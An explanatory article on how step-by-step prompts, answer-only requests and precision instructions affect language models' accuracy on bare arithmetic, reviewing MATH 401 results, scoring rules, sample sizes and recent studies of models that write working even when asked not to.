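# How step-by-step prompts and decimal-place instructions affect the arithmetic accuracy of language models

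## What is the difference between a direct answer, written working and a precision instruction?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people give them a lot of arithmetic, sometimes as a plain sum and sometimes in a question about a bill or a recipe. How often the answer is right depends on the model, the numbers and the wording of the request.

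A *direct answer* is a reply that gives the result with no working before it. A user can ask for one, or can instead add a sentence like "Let's think step by step", which is a *step-by-step prompt*. The intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer are *written working*, which most researchers call chain of thought. A *precision instruction* sets how many decimal places or significant digits the answer should have, but not how the model should reach it, so a prompt can combine one with a request for steps or a ban on them.

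### How a model writes a number

Models write in tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The model produces each token with a single pass of computation over the request and the reply so far, then adds the token to the text and begins the next pass. It makes one pass whether the token is the word "the" or the leading digit of a ten-digit product.

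Models differ in how many digits fit into a token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, give the example of 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 write 578 as one token, in one pass. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 write it one digit at a time, in three passes, so the 5 is already in the text when they produce the 7. The latest open GPT models are like Llama 3 in having a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*.

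A random guess at a three-digit answer has a one in 1,000 chance of being right whether it is written as one token or three, but a model that writes it as one token must settle all three digits in a single pass. Baeumel and colleagues found that this difference matters in training. They trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition, with the digits in reverse order so that a model never needed to foresee a carry. The five best models that used one token per digit got all 500 test sums right, while the five best that used one token per number averaged 85.3%. One-token answers can still be accurate, since the best hybrids, which read single digits but wrote the sum as one token, reached 98.9%. The models had only about 3.4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the gap in a commercial system could be much smaller.

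Grouping has mattered in large models too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a long number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) added commas to the numbers so that the groups lined up from the right, as they do on paper. Accuracy on their addition problems rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Those models are old now, and Singh and Strouse found that the gap shrank as models grew.

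### One division, three requests

The division 70 ÷ 61 comes from MATH 401, a set of 401 test problems that Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* The quotient is 1.147540983…, and its decimals never end.

A model asked for only the answer to 70 ÷ 61 has to write something like 1.1475 straight after the question. Someone doing long division on paper gets the 7 in the third decimal place easily, because by then the remainder is 46, and 61 goes into 460 seven times. In a direct answer, the 46 is never written down. The model can work it out from the text so far, "70 ÷ 61 = 1.14", since 70 − 61 × 1.14 = 0.46, but it has to do that and the next division in one pass. With three-digit tokens, 147 can be a single token, in which case the model has to do three steps of long division in one pass.

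Now suppose the user asks the model to work step by step. The model might write that 61 goes into 70 once and leaves 9, then into 90 once and leaves 29. It continues with 290 (four times, leaving 46), 460 (seven times, leaving 33) and 330 (five times, leaving 25). Each step needs one small operation on numbers already in the text, and the model then mostly copies the digits into the final answer. This uses dozens of tokens, compared with a handful for the direct answer, and an error in an early remainder carries through to every digit after it.

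The last version asks for 70 ÷ 61 to four decimal places, and the correct reply is 1.1475. This instruction specifies how many decimal places to give, but not how to work out the answer. Without it, 1.15, 1.1475 and 1.147541 would all be sensible replies. It does add a little arithmetic, because the model must check the next digit to round correctly (here it is 4, so the 5 stays). Decimal places are also counted differently from significant digits, so 1.1475 has four decimal places but five significant digits.

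Real test prompts often mix these requests. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on calculation. The prompt told each model not to explain or show steps, and to round any non-integer answer to at most 15 significant digits, which for 70 ÷ 61 gives 1.14754098360656. A low score under such a prompt could come from the ban on steps or from the demand for 15 digits, and finding out which requires a test that varies them separately.

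### What counts as a right answer

Accuracy is the share of test problems a model gets right. Under exact match, the strictest scoring rule, an answer is right only if every required digit is correct. A tolerance is the largest difference from the true value at which an answer still counts as correct. Relative error is the size of the error divided by the size of the true value.

Yuan and colleagues set their tolerance at 0.001. A reply of 1.147 to the division above is off by 0.0005 and passes. A reply of 1.15 is off by 0.0025 and fails, although many people would accept its relative error of about 0.2%. Both replies fail under exact match to four decimal places. The strictness of a fixed tolerance also depends on the size of the answer. For 45960 × 59693 = 2743490280, another MATH 401 problem, a tolerance of 0.001 amounts to exact match, since a whole-number answer is either correct or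 off by at least 1.

Relative error avoids that problem, but very wrong answers can dominate an average, so Yuan and colleagues cap each answer's relative error at 10 (and divide by 1 when the true value is smaller than 1). Kreitner and colleagues report exact match and a score based on relative error, which is roughly the fraction of 15 significant digits that are correct before the first mistake. A score of 0.2 means that about three digits were correct.

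### Prompts, settings and system messages

Recent models often write out their working without being asked. A *reasoning mode* is a built-in setting in which a model writes working before its reply, often out of the user's sight. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* gives the example of a Claude model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summarized working runs 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. Users get only a summary of the working or, by default on Anthropic's newest models, nothing. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens but bills for them.

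A step-by-step prompt is a sentence in a request, while a reasoning mode is a property of the software that the wording of a request only partly controls. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error if a request tries to turn the mode off, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject a reasoning setting of "none". Even so, neither company promises working on every question, since the models adjust how much they write to suit the difficulty of the task and Claude models may skip working on an easy one. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message to discourage working, but in the company's tests that phrase did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for its older o-series reasoning models, calls the instruction to "think step by step" unnecessary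 because those models already do so internally.

This complicates a once simple experiment, because a tester who gives a 2026 model the same sums with "answer only" and then with "step by step" may be comparing hidden working with visible working.

Instructions can also reach a model through either a user message or a system message. The user types the first. The developer of an application writes the second, which comes before the conversation and applies to every message that follows. (OpenAI's reasoning models call it a developer message.) Yuan and colleagues put "Calculate:" before the expression in the user message and "You are an accurate calculator." in the system message. They also tested a version of the system message that added a request for four decimal places, so a reader can separate the effect of the precision instruction from that of the calculator sentence. Kreitner and colleagues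 put the instructions to show no steps and to give 15 digits together in the system message.

### Word problems and bare expressions

A *bare expression* is arithmetic in symbols, such as 70 ÷ 61 or (4 × 64) × (39 + 12). A *word problem* puts the arithmetic in a story, so the solver has to read the story and plan the calculation before doing it. The step-by-step prompt was developed on word problems.

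In 2022 the standard way to get a model to do a new task was to show it a few solved examples first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written steps to these examples in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. An ordinary example would state that Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, then give the answer, 11. Theirs put the steps before the answer: 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Wei and colleagues also tested rival explanations. Accuracy stayed about the same as with no working when a row of dots replaced the steps, and when the steps came after the answer. Only meaningful text before the answer helped, as one would expect if each token draws on the ones before it.

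Also in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question could do much of this without any examples. They tested text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, a gain of 61 percentage points ("points" from here on). On GSM8K it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

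These numbers made the sentence famous, but they are weak evidence about bare expressions. In one of Kojima and colleagues' examples, a juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the question is how many blue golf balls there are. The direct answer was 8. With the added sentence, the model wrote out both halvings and reached 4. The arithmetic, 16 ÷ 2 ÷ 2, is very easy, and the 8 could just as well come from a misreading as from a miscalculation. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong GSM8K solutions by LaMDA, another Google model, and judged that 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. The rest were nearly correct, with slips such as a calculation error or a missing step. A bare expression leaves much less room for misunderstanding because it already shows which operations to perform. Kreitner and colleagues complain that popular word-problem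 tests "conflate arithmetic with language understanding" and mostly use whole numbers from a narrow range.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, scored planning and calculation separately for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on two word-problem sets. Without written working, calculation was by far the models' main weakness, and written working helped mainly with calculation. If that holds generally, the gains from written working on word problems come largely from better arithmetic, and some should carry over to a long bare expression, which is also a chain of small operations.

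It is much less clear whether these gains carry over to 70 ÷ 61, a single operation that takes several steps to work out digit by digit. Written working helped little on word problems with only one operation. On two sets of easier problems that need no multi-step calculation, Kojima and colleagues' sentence raised accuracy from 74.6% to 78.0% on one and lowered it from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other. Wei and colleagues saw very small or negative changes on one-step problems. But the arithmetic in such problems is easy, so there was little for written working to fix, and the results don't show what it does for one hard division.

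Kojima and colleagues measured the 61-point gain against a prompt that began the model's reply with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which left no room for working before the number. The gain is therefore the difference between a model that had to answer at once and one that was invited to work through the problem first. Someone who types a sum into a chatbot without either prompt is in neither situation, and gets whatever the model does by default.

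## What did the first broad test of bare arithmetic find about step-by-step prompts?

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues gave ChatGPT the bare expressions in MATH 401 twice, once with the prompt "Calculate:" and once with "Let us solve this equation step by step". ChatGPT got 74% of the problems right with "Calculate:" and 66% with the step-by-step prompt. Asking for steps didn't raise accuracy on any type of problem. The result surprised Yuan and colleagues because a year earlier Kojima and colleagues had raised accuracy on word problems by 61 points with a similar sentence.

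ChatGPT was already writing out steps for the long expressions when prompted with "Calculate:", so the 8-point drop with the step-by-step prompt doesn't necessarily mean that writing out steps makes a model worse at arithmetic. About half of the drop comes from 50 problems, where many of the step-by-step replies probably contained no usable answer.

### The 401 problems

MATH 401 consists of Euler's equation, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, and 16 groups of 25 problems. Six groups are addition and subtraction, with numbers from under 10 to nearly a trillion, including one group with negative numbers and one with decimals. Three are multiplication (integers up to 100, decimals up to 10 and integers up to 100,000), and one is division of integers up to 100, which is where 70 ÷ 61 comes from. Two are powers, one with whole numbers, as in 7^4, and one with decimals, as in 2.242^3.7342. The last four are sums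 and products with e or π, long expressions with brackets, trigonometric functions, and logarithms. The long expressions use only whole numbers up to 100, so they are hard mostly because they have many operations.

Yuan and colleagues computed the true answers in Python and rounded them to four decimal places. Their paper contains two errors. It lists division as group 10, but the discussion of results calls it group 11, which is whole-number powers in the list. The list must be right, because group 11 counts as easy, and ChatGPT scored 100% on the easy groups but only 80% on division. An example in the appendix also gives 5.0 × 0.09 as 0.045 instead of 0.45, which is probably a typing error because the answers were computed in Python.

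ChatGPT scored 100% on the eight easy groups out of 16 with the prompt "Calculate:", so on half of the test a step-by-step prompt could lower its score but not raise it. Some of the hard groups also left little room for improvement. ChatGPT got all the whole-number powers right and essentially none of the decimal ones, and a few lines of schoolbook working will not produce 2.242^3.7342 to three decimal places. Written working was most likely to help on the long expressions, the big multiplications and perhaps the divisions.

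### How the scoring reads a reply

A reply with written working contains many numbers, so the scoring program that Yuan and colleagues used deletes any in parentheses and takes the last one left as the answer. It converts a fraction to a decimal, except in the division group, where a fraction such as 70/61 would just repeat the question. The reply is correct if the resulting number falls within the tolerance of 0.001. A reply with no number counts as wrong and gets the maximum relative error of 10.

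This works well only when a reply ends with its result. If a reply ended with "so the logarithm is 2.9015, rounded to 4 decimal places", the program would read the answer as 4.

The rule used to find the answer in a model's reply can change a result by much more than 8 points. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model on GSM8K and scored the same replies with three different rules. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The highest figure came from taking the last number, as Yuan and colleagues did, so their rule is not a bad one in general. *MathEval* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reuses MATH 401 as one of its 22 test sets, used GPT-4 to pick out the answers because minor changes in a model's output could lead to very different scores under hand-written rules.

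### Where the eight points went

The table gives the comparison as Yuan and colleagues reported it, with the number of problems in each row.

| Type of problem | Problems | Accuracy, "Calculate:" | Accuracy, step by step | Relative error, "Calculate:" | Relative error, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's equation | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Addition and subtraction | 150 | 97% | 94% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
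| Multiplication and division | 100 | 69% | 61% | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Powers | 50 | 50% | 48% | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Irrational numbers | 25 | 64% | 28% | 1.73 | 4.89 |
| Long expressions | 25 | 68% | 64% | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Trigonometry | 25 | 44% | 40% | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Logarithms | 25 | 56% | 28% | 0.80 | 5.37 |
| All | 401 | 74% | 66% | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The eight-point drop amounts to about 32 of the 401 problems. Half of it comes from two groups that together make up an eighth of the test. ChatGPT went from 16 right answers to 7 in the irrational-number group and from 14 to 7 in the logarithm group. On the other 351 problems, the gap between the prompts is between 4 and 5 points.

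The relative errors in those two groups are strangely large. With the step-by-step prompt, ChatGPT got 18 of 25 problems wrong in each group, and the average relative error was 4.89 for irrational numbers and 5.37 for logarithms. Right answers add almost nothing to these averages, so the wrong answers must have averaged about 7, where the maximum is 10. Ordinary slips produce much smaller errors. Writing 5.76 instead of 5.86 for e + π, for example, is a relative error of under 2%. To score 10, a reply has to give something like 11 times the true value, or no number at all.

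Judging from the averages, many of these replies probably had no usable number. Either ChatGPT never gave a numerical answer, or the program picked up a number that wasn't the answer. For example, if the program read the answer to log₁₀(797) as 797, the relative error would hit the cap. Yuan and colleagues defined a measure for replies without numbers, the non-number ratio, but did not report it for this comparison.

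The paper also reports that, in the "Calculate:" run, ChatGPT sometimes took e to be a possible variable and gave no answer, and that its explanations of logarithms may have misled the scoring program. Adding a system message that called ChatGPT an accurate calculator fixed part of this. The step-by-step prompt may well have made both problems worse, because it encourages more explanation and asks the model to "solve this equation", which wrongly suggests that an expression like e + π contains an unknown. "Calculate:" makes clear that the user wants a number. The two prompts therefore differ in more than whether they ask for steps, and a cleaner experiment would have kept "Calculate:" in both.

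The losses in multiplication and division look similar. There the average relative error rose from 0.20 to 0.66, a total increase of 46 over 100 problems. No single reply can add more than 10, so at least five replies must have become much worse. ChatGPT had already failed all 25 of the hardest multiplications, products of numbers up to 100,000, so the net loss in correct answers came from the other 75 problems, which are products like 78 × 64, products of small decimals, and simple divisions. It seems unlikely that writing out steps made ChatGPT worse at 78 × 64. A change in how it presented its answers seems more likely, but Yuan and colleagues published too few of the replies to settle this. Their tolerance was also so strict that the program marked some divisions wrong when ChatGPT gave two correct decimal places.

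### Two replies with working

Yuan and colleagues read the replies to explain why step-by-step prompts hadn't helped. With "Calculate:", ChatGPT answered easy problems directly but wrote out steps for long expressions without being asked. So on the long expressions, where steps should matter most, both prompts mostly produced written working, and the scores were 17 and 16 out of 25. Later models also do this. When Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open models word problems with no instruction about working, every reply was longer than a bare answer.

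One problem from the long-expression group, (88 − 42) × (33 × 41) − (13 − 27) = 62,252, shows how close the two conditions were.

With the prompt "Calculate:", ChatGPT worked out each bracket separately: 88 − 42 = 46, 33 × 41 = 1353 and 13 − 27 = −14. It then multiplied 46 by 1353 to get 62,238, noted that subtracting a negative number is the same as adding a positive one, and added 14 to get the correct answer.

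With the step-by-step prompt, ChatGPT correctly simplified all three brackets in one line, to 46 × 1353 − (−14), and turned that into 46 × 1353 + 14. It then wrote that 46 × 1353 is 62,338, which is 100 too many, and finished with 62,352. The relative error is less than 0.2%, but with a tolerance of 0.001 the answer counts as wrong.

Both replies have the right plan and nearly the same steps, but they differ in one digit of the product 46 × 1353. In both, ChatGPT calculated that product in one step, without splitting it into 40 × 1353 = 54,120 and 6 × 1353 = 8,118 as most people would on paper. So ChatGPT still answered the hardest step directly. A prompt that asks for steps doesn't specify how small they should be, and here ChatGPT stopped at a two-digit by four-digit multiplication.

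The difference could also be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models at their default settings, under which the models pick each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different replies. On a second try, ChatGPT might have answered 62,238 with the step-by-step prompt, or 62,338 with "Calculate:".

Writing out the steps also gives a model more chances to make a mistake and then build on it. In a reply about the sine of −3.75π, ChatGPT planned to subtract multiples of 2π until the angle fell between 0 and 2π, but subtracting moves a negative angle further from that range. It correctly wrote −3.75π as −11.78096. Then it added 2π, which is the right direction, but got −9.42477 instead of about −5.49779. The wrong number is −3π, which ChatGPT had just written in the same calculation, so it looks like a copying error. The sine of −3π is 0, and the correct answer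 to the problem is 0.7071.

### Direct answers to long expressions

With the prompt "Calculate:", ChatGPT sometimes answered long expressions directly instead of writing out steps. Yuan and colleagues observed that it was then "very likely to generate wrong answers". This remark is the paper's most direct evidence on whether written steps help with bare arithmetic, and unlike the main comparison, it suggests that they help a lot.

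But this is only a remark, and Yuan and colleagues did not say how many of the 25 replies answered without steps or how many of those were wrong. The model also chose when to skip the steps. The remark understates how much the steps mattered if the model skipped them on expressions that looked easy, and overstates it if the model skipped them on expressions that were hard to plan. Only a test in which the same model answers the same expressions with and without steps can show how much the steps matter.

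GPT-4 provides a second piece of evidence. It worked through every long expression step by step and got 24 of 25 right (96%), against ChatGPT's 17. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the two models were equally good. But GPT-4 was also better at other arithmetic. For example, it got every division right, while ChatGPT got 80%, so some of its lead on long expressions must come from more accurate individual steps. Yuan and colleagues listed always working step by step as one of four ways in which GPT-4 outperformed ChatGPT, and their data don't separate its effect from those of the other three.

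Yuan and colleagues also tested the two models differently. They queried ChatGPT through OpenAI's programming interface but typed GPT-4's problems into the chat page, because GPT-4 had just come out and its requests were capped. They told GPT-4 that it was an accurate calculator and should calculate to four decimal places, while ChatGPT's 68% came from the prompt "Calculate:" without that message. The mismatch probably didn't inflate GPT-4's score, because ChatGPT scored only 60% on the long expressions when it got the same message.

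GPT-4 was also given only the groups that ChatGPT had not fully solved. These included the long expressions, so the 96% was actually measured. The overall score of 84% is less reliable because it covers groups that GPT-4 never saw, which Yuan and colleagues presumably counted as all correct. That may well be fair for sums like 5 + 9. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on a family of models from Alibaba, repeats their MATH 401 scores of 83.5% for GPT-4 and 75.1% for GPT-3.5. In the same table, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics gets 85.0%, six problems more than GPT-4, which had probably answered only about half of the test.

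GPT-4 had no advantage over ChatGPT in one group, the large multiplications, where both models got all 25 problems wrong. ChatGPT's answer to 71786 × 21638 was 1,551,402,068, but the true product is 1,553,305,468. The first three digits and the last two are right, and most of the middle is wrong. GPT-4 made similar mistakes. It was almost perfect on strings of small operations with numbers under 100, but it could not multiply two five-digit numbers. Two years later, with stronger models, Kreitner and colleagues still found that models without a reasoning mode did very poorly on multiplication and division, and that performance improved only with a large number of reasoning tokens.

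### What 25 problems can show

Each group has 25 problems, so the drop in accuracy on long expressions from 68% to 64% amounts to one problem.

The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary across sets of similar problems, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n problems. For p = 0.68 and n = 25, it is about 9 points. A 95% confidence interval around ChatGPT's score on long expressions runs from roughly 48% to 83%. A step-by-step prompt could therefore have raised or lowered accuracy by 10 points, and the effect could easily have gone undetected in this group.

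The bigger rows do somewhat better. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, the overall 8-point difference has a standard error of a little over 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it. Without the irrational numbers and logarithms, the remaining gap of 4 to 5 points has about the same standard error, and chance could plausibly produce it. Both prompts used the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem would be more precise, but that requires the individual results.

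Even if the gap were too large to be chance, the steps might not have caused it, because accuracy in the same paper also varied widely between prompts that don't mention steps. ChatGPT scored 75% with its best prompt and 65% with two dollar signs, which open a formula in the typesetting language LaTeX. For text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the best and worst prompts were 13 points apart. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored 28% with a LaTeX command that begins an equation and 5% with "Calculate:". An 8-point difference between two particular sentences is therefore weak evidence about the effect of written working in general, and Yuan and colleagues tried only one step-by-step sentence on one model.

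*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) still used 25 problems per operation while developing very small arithmetic models, but used 4,000 held-out problems for its main results. The long-expression comparison would also need many more problems to bring the standard error of the difference between two prompts down to 2 points. It would take about 1,100 long expressions per prompt, 44 times as many as MATH 401 contains.

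## Does a request for the answer alone produce a direct answer?

Often it doesn't, because many models write out their working even when the prompt tells them not to. The gain from a step-by-step prompt is usually measured as the accuracy with written working minus the accuracy of the direct answers. If some of the supposedly direct answers contain working, this method underestimates the gain.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, tested the step-by-step prompt on ChatGPT a year after the prompt had worked with a GPT-3 model. It no longer helped on arithmetic word problems, because ChatGPT already wrote out its steps without the instruction. The prompt still worked on other kinds of reasoning task.

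Chen and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on these arithmetic tasks together with an instruction to reason in steps, and that ChatGPT had memorized the instruction. That may be right for well-known sets of word problems. But ChatGPT also wrote steps for the long expressions in MATH 401, which were new, when the prompt was only "Calculate:". A general tendency to show the working for calculations therefore seems more likely than memory of particular questions.

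### Three versions of every question

In a November 2026 study, Ariel and colleagues began by reviewing 20 published comparisons between a direct answer and some other way of prompting. Only four tried to stop the model from writing out its working, including one by Kojima and colleagues, who began the model's reply with an answer phrase. In the other 16, the prompt requested a bare answer, included solved examples without steps, or simply stated the question. The model could reply at any length, so the supposedly direct answers could include working.

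The experiment used 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with any reasoning mode switched off. The models answered all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and the 398 questions with plain-number answers in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The experiment also included two test sets of logic, language and general knowledge. Every question came in three versions, all of which asked for the final answer in a box, made with a typesetting command, so that a program could easily find it.

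The step-by-step prompt included "Let's think step by step." The prompt for the requested direct answer asked for the final answer without any working. For the forced direct answer, Ariel and colleagues used the same prompt as for the requested direct answer, but they started the model's reply with the opening of the answer box and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, so it could do little except fill in the box.

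They ran each version under 24 templates, drawn at random from a bank of prompts that varied in wording and punctuation, and averaged the results. This addresses a weakness of the MATH 401 comparison, which used only one sentence of each kind.

One MATH-500 question asks what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. The answer is 3/2. With the step-by-step prompt, a Qwen3 model answered correctly in 218 tokens. Asked for only the final answer, it still explained the rule for dividing by a fraction and used 84 tokens. When its reply was forced to begin inside the answer box, it wrote "10 × 3/2" in 12 tokens, which was wrong. All three replies evidently used the right rule, but the forced one gave an answer before working out what the question asked for. Forcing an answer can therefore reduce accuracy for reasons other than bad arithmetic.

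### The share of long answers

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and use *w* for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. Averaged over the 29 models, *w* was 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and on GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Even with the bluntest request, "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances.", *w* was still 33%.

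On MATH-500, the long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the same models' forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and their step-by-step answers 46.9%. The accuracy of the long answers was therefore about 70% of the way from that of the forced answers to that of the step-by-step answers. Short requested answers were about as accurate as forced ones, at 24.3% against 27.9%.

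This suggests a simple correction. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with the step-by-step prompt and *F* its accuracy with forced answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones and short requested answers as accurate as forced ones. Then

requested accuracy = *w* × *C* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

and subtracting this from *C* gives

gain over requested answers = (1 − *w*) × (*C* − *F*).

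A model with *w* = 0 shows the full gain. A model that always writes working has *w* = 1, and its measured gain is zero however much the working helps, which may be why the step-by-step prompt did not improve ChatGPT's accuracy on long expressions.

Alibaba's commercial flagship, Qwen4-Max, is a good test because its reasoning mode can be switched off and its reply can be started for it. When asked for the answer alone on the 398 MATH-500 questions, it gave a long reply 79% of the time. The step-by-step prompt raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers, so the correction predicts a gain over requested answers of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9.

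The 16.0 figure shows how much written working improves Qwen4-Max's accuracy, but most of that gain occurs whether or not the user asks for steps. The 2.7 figure is therefore the relevant one for deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to a request.

The correction also works fairly well on the larger open models that Ariel and colleagues tested afterwards. All gains in the table are in points, and the fourth column is the third multiplied by 1 − *w*. The figures for the open models count correct answers even when the format is wrong.

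| Model and test set | *w* | Gain over forced answers | Predicted gain over requested answers | Measured gain over requested answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max, MATH-500 | 79% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen4-Max, GSM8K (100 questions) | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MATH-500 | 38.5% | 40.4 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 41.4% | 60.6 | 35.5 | 38.8 |
| Mistral Large 3, GSM8K | 0.3% | 40.6 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
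| Qwen3.5 122B, GSM8K | 0.3% | 45.8 | 45.7 | 56.8 |

Five of the six predictions are within about 3 points. Two effects plausibly explain the smaller errors. Long requested answers are a little less accurate than proper step-by-step ones, which makes the prediction too low, as with Llama. Models also write out their working more often on harder questions, where it presumably helps more, which makes the prediction too high. The prediction in the last row fails because of the forced answers.

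A second consequence is that gains over requested answers aren't comparable between a model with a *w* of 5% and one with a *w* of 80%. For about one pair of models in five, switching from requested to forced answers reversed which of the two gained more from the step-by-step prompt. Kojima and colleagues reported that larger models gain more. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight series of models with requested answers but in only four with forced answers.

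### Changing one sentence, or adding examples

The clearest evidence that working in the requested answers causes these effects comes from a test in which Ariel and colleagues changed only the sentence that asks for the final answer. They wrote four wordings of it and reran both test sets with each. In 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, *w* differed by at least 20 points between wordings. In all of these cases, requested accuracy rose with *w*, while forced accuracy hardly changed.

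Averaged over models, requested answers on GSM8K were 6.8 to 17.8 points more accurate than forced answers, depending on which of the four sentences the prompt contained. Ariel and colleagues also tried the blunt prompt that forbade working and a prompt with no instruction about working, which produced a long answer every time. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six requests. The gain a tester reports from a step-by-step prompt over "the direct answer" therefore depends partly on the wording used to request the direct answer.

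Solved examples suppress working much better than instructions do. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions with only their answers before the real GSM8K question, *w* fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, apparently because the models copied the format. With requested answers, the examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average. With forced answers, where there was no working to lose, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so the loss with requested answers came from suppressing the working.

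This partly restores confidence in some of the older results. Wei and colleagues' ordinary prompts included eight examples that gave only the answers, and Ariel and colleagues count that as an unconstrained baseline. These prompts probably produced direct answers more consistently than that label suggests, because a model that has just seen eight such examples tends to follow the same format.

### Another test of the same habit

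*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by examining the text of the replies instead of counting tokens. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the text around each answer contained an actual reasoning step. Five human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 on an average of 98.8% of labels.

Asking for the answer alone produced a direct answer only some of the time, and it lowered accuracy when it did. On GSM8K and MATH, with reasoning modes off or at their lowest setting and no instruction about working, 99.7% of replies contained at least one step of working. With the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning.", 62.0% still did. Among the five models whose reasoning mode can be switched off completely, the share of replies containing only an answer rose from almost zero to about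 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

Lei and colleagues also began the reply for four of the models with "The answer is" and an open box. Accuracy on the two mathematics sets fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. It fell less on yes/no questions (9 points) and multiple-choice questions (18 points).

They then changed only the form of the answer for one set of mathematics questions. Qwen3-32B replied with a bare answer to 62.5% of the questions when it had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, 10.5% when it had to choose from a list, and none when it had to produce the number itself. An expression such as 70 ÷ 61 belongs with the last group, since the request offers no candidate answers. It may still get a direct answer more often than a word problem does, because there is no story to work through.

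Starting the model's reply with an answer box doesn't always produce a direct answer. Lei and colleagues found that some models reasoned inside the box, while others filled it in, explained their answer and then gave a different one. The researchers scored only the first box, so a correction didn't count. The 16-token limit that Ariel and colleagues used prevents most of this, but a short calculation still fits.

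### What a forced answer does to the model

Forcing an answer does more than remove the working, and it has unexpected effects on some models. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote almost no working, with a *w* of 4% on MATH-500. Its requested answers were right 36.2% of the time and its forced answers 50.7%, although both kinds came with almost no working.

Qwen3.5 122B, the model that failed in the table, did the same thing on GSM8K, scoring 40.2% when asked for a direct answer and 51.2% when forced to give one. Ariel and colleagues did not explain why starting the reply helped these two models. They conclude that neither kind of direct answer isolates the effect of reasoning, which is plainly true for models like these.

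The scoring rule also has a large effect on the results for Qwen3.5 122B, which usually gave the bare number without the box that the prompt asked for. When a program reads only the box, the model's accuracy on GSM8K with the answer-only prompt is 11.4%, which would make the gain from the step-by-step prompt 85 points instead of 57.

Answer length also roughly indicates whether a model showed its working. A language model that judged a sample of 2,525 requested answers found a reasoning step in at most 1% of the short ones, so short answers are nearly always direct. Among the long ones, it found a step in 63% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the others only added text, such as a restatement of the question, so *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. Ariel and colleagues found that the judge's count explained the difference between requested and forced accuracy better than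 *w* did, but *w* is much easier to get, and 50 questions were enough to estimate it closely on mathematics.

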